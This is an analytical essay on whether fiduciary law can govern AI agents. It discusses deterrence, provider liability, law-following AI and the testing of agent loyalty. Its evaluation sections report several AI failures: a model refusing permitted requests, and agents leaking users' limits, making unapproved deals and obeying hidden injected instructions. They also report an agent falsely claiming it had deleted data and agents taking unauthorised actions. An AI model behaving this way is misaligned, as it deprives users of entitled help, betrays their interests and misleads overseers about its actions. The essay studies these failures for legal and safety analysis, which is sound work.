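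Congress would have to keep the list short, because Ruth might start agreeing without reading if her AI agent interrupted her over every bill. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent often stop approving each action. A request to change the beneficiary of her life insurance would be rare enough to get her attention. If she had lost capacity, though, her agreement would not be a safeguard. The AI agent would need to ask Daniel or a guardian, and neither the draft nor the brief provides for that.

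## Whether the safeguards need an agent who can be punished

Warner's bill and the Stanford proposal both assume that fiduciary duties can protect people when software makes the decisions. The main objection is an argument about punishment:

1. The law can safely give a fiduciary wide discretion because anyone who abuses it may have to repay the loss, give up the position and live with the disgrace.
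2. None of this can happen to an AI agent, which has no money, licence or legal personality.
3. So the discretion that people give an AI agent has lost its support.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues make a version of this case in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. They argue that agency law works by turning the agent's self-interest into a reason for loyalty. Daniel may be tempted to take Ruth's savings, but he could lose his reputation, income and freedom if he did.

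Punishment is less reliable for human agents than the first premise suggests. Cappy Marsman's trustee and Robert McLean's protector both paid nothing. The Canadian advisers who invested their own money in the same expensive funds as their clients didn't know they were doing anything wrong, so no threat could have corrected them. But court cases mostly record failures of deterrence. Nobody counts the agents who considered taking the money and didn't, so the threat may still do a lot of good.

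The conclusion is also too strong, because several safeguards don't depend on the agent fearing punishment. An insurer can refuse an unauthorised change of beneficiary, a court can undo a transfer, and a bank can cut off a dismissed agent's access. All of these would work against an AI agent. The argument does show that Ruth loses whatever protection came from Daniel worrying about the consequences.

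### Deterrence or loyal judgment

How much that matters depends partly on what fiduciary duties are for. In 1993 the American scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel described them as a substitute for a detailed contract. Ruth can't list everything Daniel mustn't do, so he faces the threat of damages for anything she would have forbidden if she had thought of it. Robert Sitkoff, who later helped draft the directed trust act, extended this kind of analysis to trusts in 2004. Beneficiaries often can't watch a trustee closely or take their money elsewhere, so they depend more on the threat of liability to restrain the trustee.

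On this view, someone who can improve the agent's behaviour must be liable when it goes wrong, but the agent itself need not feel the threat of punishment. With software, the provider can be the one who is liable.

Other scholars think loyalty is more than a response to incentives. For Lionel Smith, it requires fiduciaries to exercise their judgment for reasons that serve the beneficiary. This explains why a court will overturn a trustee's spiteful refusal to pay for Ruth's roof, even if a fair-minded trustee could also have refused. Paul Miller bases loyalty on the fiduciary's power, which comes from someone else and so may be used only for that person, whether or not the fiduciary is tempted to do otherwise.

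Smith's account is harder to apply to software. An AI agent might make exactly the payments a loyal trustee would, yet have no reasons in Smith's sense. The law firm ZwillGen, which ties fiduciary duty to human conscience, warns that using AI agents in place of professionals may replace a duty of loyalty and judgment with product liability, which deals with safety and defects. Ruth could lose a lot of protection by that change, because an AI agent that reliably books the hotel paying the highest commission may have no defect in the ordinary sense.

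Miller's account seems easier to extend, because a company can accept power over Ruth's money and owe her the duties that come with it. Banks already serve as trustees, even though a bank has no conscience apart from those of the people who run it.

### Putting a company behind the software

One response would be to make AI agents legal persons, so that they could own property and be defendants. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that this is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders, who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents, by contrast, act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable person who is responsible.

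Legal personality alone would help Ruth very little, because she could sue an AI agent that had no money and recover nothing. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) conclude that the law can settle who answers for an AI agent's conduct without granting the agent personhood.

The Stanford brief places the duty of loyalty on the companies behind the agent. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For*, gives the same answer to the objection that a tool, like a hammer, can't be a fiduciary.

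Few companies have volunteered to accept duties of loyalty or care. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted these duties and all left users with most of the risk of relying on the product. Paying for a premium plan generally didn't change this. But companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's agent for limited purposes, because this helps keep clients' communications with their lawyers legally protected. So providers can accept such duties when customers insist on them.

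Making providers liable doesn't automatically recreate the pressure on Daniel. Suppose a fault costs each of a million users $12 a year, and $500,000 of testing would have prevented it. If one user in a thousand notices and claims, the provider pays $12,000, so skipping the tests is cheaper. If a regulator has a one-in-five chance of making the provider repay the full $12 million, the expected cost is $2.4 million and the tests are worth doing. Genasci Smith and colleagues also doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, because users can't see most disloyal choices and lose little from each one.

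A provider also has to respond to the threat of liability months earlier than Daniel, when it decides what to build and how thoroughly to test it. Daniel can still reconsider while he is writing himself a cheque.

### Standards for an agent without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended, such as the rule that an exculpation clause does not cover dishonesty. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that such rules could excuse harm done by software because software has no intentions. They propose that courts treat an AI program as intending the foreseeable results of its actions, or ask whether the people who designed and used it took reasonable care.

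They argue that the law considers people's states of mind in order to protect their liberty. An American who criticises a politician is liable for defamation only if they knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was, because a stricter rule would frighten people out of speaking. Software has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened, so that reason for leniency doesn't apply to it.

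Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a person with an AI agent, so a company that uses software to do a fiduciary's job should owe the highest standard of care. This would close the gap left by trust law's focus on honesty, which may not protect Ruth if nobody at the provider thought about her. But the principle can also hurt her, because they think someone whose AI agent makes a contract can't object that they didn't know what it was doing. A user might therefore be held to a hotel booking she didn't want.

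To apply a standard of reasonable care, courts also need something to compare the agent with. Cheong and colleagues point out that courts can use licensing exams, professional codes and decades of malpractice cases to determine what a competent broker does. For AI agents there are only benchmarks, which rank models without establishing what counts as acceptable. The human standard could serve as a minimum until a better one develops.

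Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would use the law before harm occurs, as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. They would do much of this through APIs, the interfaces through which one program makes requests of another. If a bank's API offers no way to change a beneficiary, the agent can't do it, however badly it has misunderstood Ruth. They think this can control software better than penalties control people. An API can enforce limits on authority, but it can't detect whether the agent chose an insurer for Ruth's benefit. For that, Desai and Riedl want developers to train models to value loyalty, which they say current practice leaves out.

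In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) worry more about agents that are too loyal. A human agent may refuse to hide Ruth's rental income from the tax authorities because he could go to prison. An AI agent that aimed only to please her might hide it. *Law-Following AI* proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents and requiring companies, at least in high-stakes uses such as government, to design agents that refuse illegal orders. Both measures would supplement the liability of the people behind the agent, and would matter most where that liability is weak, as when officials have immunity.

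Training an agent to follow the law takes the place of the fear of punishment, so the safeguards depend on how well the training works. Cheong and colleagues cite research in which people bypassed models' safety training fairly cheaply. They also note that a provider can train a model to follow the provider's own preferences as well as the law.

### Many companies, one agent

Holding "the provider" responsible is harder when there are several. Cheong and colleagues describe one company training the model, another running it, a third building the agent around it and others supplying its tools. If the agent overpays for Ruth's insurance, any of them might have caused it, and she can't see their instructions or internal records.

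The usual rule that makes employers pay for employees' wrongs also fits AI agents badly. It depends on whether the employee was acting within the scope of the job, and courts often look for personal motives or human failings such as drunkenness, which an AI agent doesn't have. An earlier draft of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, considers treating the AI agent as the provider's subagent, but a subagent must be personally liable to the principal. The draft concludes that the only plausible arrangement is for the provider to be the agent in law and take full responsibility.

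That seems right for Ruth, who needs one company to sue. The provider could then recover its losses from whichever supplier was at fault, and could more easily negotiate for access to the records than she could. Cheong and colleagues also suggest strict liability for some kinds of harm, and requiring defendants who control the evidence to prove they weren't at fault. A developer might still argue that nobody could have predicted how its agent went wrong, but *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on personal injury law, argues that an unusual or obscure chain of causes shouldn't be an excuse.

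Noam Kolt, a legal scholar whose work Desai and Riedl cite, argues that incentives don't work on software as they do on people, and that human supervisors may struggle to follow an AI agent's decisions when it makes them very quickly, in large numbers and for reasons they can't interpret. Making the provider pay addresses the incentive problem better than the supervision problem.

Scholars also disagree about whether this needs legislation. The Stanford brief calls for a statute. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, thinks courts can start now, since they have long found fiduciary relationships in new settings by examining the facts. He would look at how a company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself, and how users rely on it. A company that sold an AI "financial adviser" would owe duties within that role and couldn't disclaim them in its terms of service. The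 case would be weaker for a general chatbot that a lonely user came to treat as an adviser.

Marks's test doesn't depend on Congress, and it would stop companies from advertising trust and then disclaiming it. But neither Ruth nor the provider could be sure of the answer until a judge had examined the facts.

### Tests of loyalty and obedience

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents behave when given a fiduciary's duties. For Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, Greenwood wrote a contract that sets out an agent's duties, and a file of permissions such as a $200 limit per purchase and two approved sellers. He gave both to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, along with 40 consumer requests and 7 business ones. Automatic checks tested for particular behaviour, and another model judged whether each reply matched what a loyal agent should do.

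The model passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones. In all seven failures, it refused something it was allowed to do. When a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that valuations were outside its authority, though the file restricted only purchases. It also declined to recommend a restaurant. At least one refusal looks defensible, since the user had asked for a credit report on another person. Human trustees sometimes refuse reasonable requests because they fear a lawsuit. The model faced no such threat, but a prompt that listed many duties apparently made it just as unhelpful.

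The passes are limited evidence. The model always offered a chance to confirm before a purchase, but it could only write replies, not buy anything. Only three scenarios tested whether a commission influenced its advice. Passing all three can't rule out an agent that is disloyal more often than not, because an agent that fails each test with probability *p* passes all three with probability (1 − *p*)³, which is still 5% when *p* is 63%.

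Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates*, built a larger and harder test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. A model negotiates a refund, a medical bill or the sale of a bicycle for a simulated user, who sets a limit, keeps some facts private and wants the final say on certain offers. The other side is a program that follows fixed rules, so every model faces the same opponent. Each of 252 situations comes in seven versions with different tactics, such as false urgency or instructions hidden in a message, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 1,435 of them.

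| Share of negotiations in which the model | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Got the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality | 6% | 75% |
| Told the other side the user's limit | 2% | 80% |
| Agreed to terms worse than the limit | 1% | 26% |
| Made a deal or shared a document without the approval it needed | 2% | 23% |
| Obeyed a hidden instruction, when there was one | 5% | 57% |

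At least one breach occurred in 48% of the agreements. Most models were better at keeping to the user's limit than at keeping it secret. Suppose Ruth will sell her bicycle for as little as $300 and the buyer would pay up to $400. If her agent says she can't go below $300, the programmed buyer offers exactly $300. The agent has kept to her limit, but revealing it may have cost her $100.

Liu tried two remedies on one model. Giving it a checklist of fiduciary duties made no significant difference. A separate program designed to block unapproved deals stopped nearly all of them, but did nothing to keep the model from revealing secrets. External controls can evidently enforce the limits of an agent's authority more easily than they can make it keep secrets.

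These results provide little evidence about the best AI agents of late 2026. Liu tested no leading commercial models, and turned off or limited reasoning in the tested models that could reason at length. The programmed opponent also exploits a disclosed limit more aggressively than current AI negotiators usually do. Neither Liu nor Greenwood tested people, so these studies don't show whether Daniel would have done better.

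Evidence from other settings also gives reason for caution. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite an August 2026 UK AI Security Institute report, which found that agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases.

### One fault, a million users

Ruth or a regulator could test an AI agent on 3,000 imaginary requests for gifts before she appoints it, which she can't do with Daniel. If it passed all 3,000, its failure rate on requests like those would probably be below 0.1%, by the same calculation as before. The tests would have to resemble her real affairs. They would also need repeating, even between updates, because the 14 agents in an evaluation cited by Cheong and colleagues often completed a task on one run and failed it on the next.

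An AI agent also has the advantage of keeping complete logs, which a nephew does not, but its own account of its actions is less dependable. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that assured a researcher it had deleted some names when they were still in its working memory. They also cite experiments in which models gave plausible explanations that left out what had influenced their answers. A bank's record of the payments is therefore better evidence than the agent's explanation of them.

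AI agents differ most from human agents in how their failures are spread. Suppose a million people each have a human agent with a 1% chance of losing them $1,000 in a year. If the agents' mistakes are independent, about 10,000 people will lose money, and the total will almost certainly be close to $10 million. Now suppose all million people use the same AI agent, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that costs every one of them $1,000. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but in most years nobody loses anything, and in a year when the fault occurs the total is $1 billion.

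Suppose a fault in an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of costing a million users $1,000 each. A provider worth $200 million couldn't pay the $1 billion in claims, and each user would get back at most $200. The provider's expected loss would be only $2 million a year, a fifth of the expected harm to users, so it would have too little reason to prevent the fault. Insurance or a required reserve could cover some of the difference, though an insurer would also face a million claims at once.

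Once somebody finds the fault, a single correction can at least protect every user, whereas dismissing Daniel protects only Ruth. But switching to another provider might not protect her from the fault, since both companies may have built their agents on the same model.
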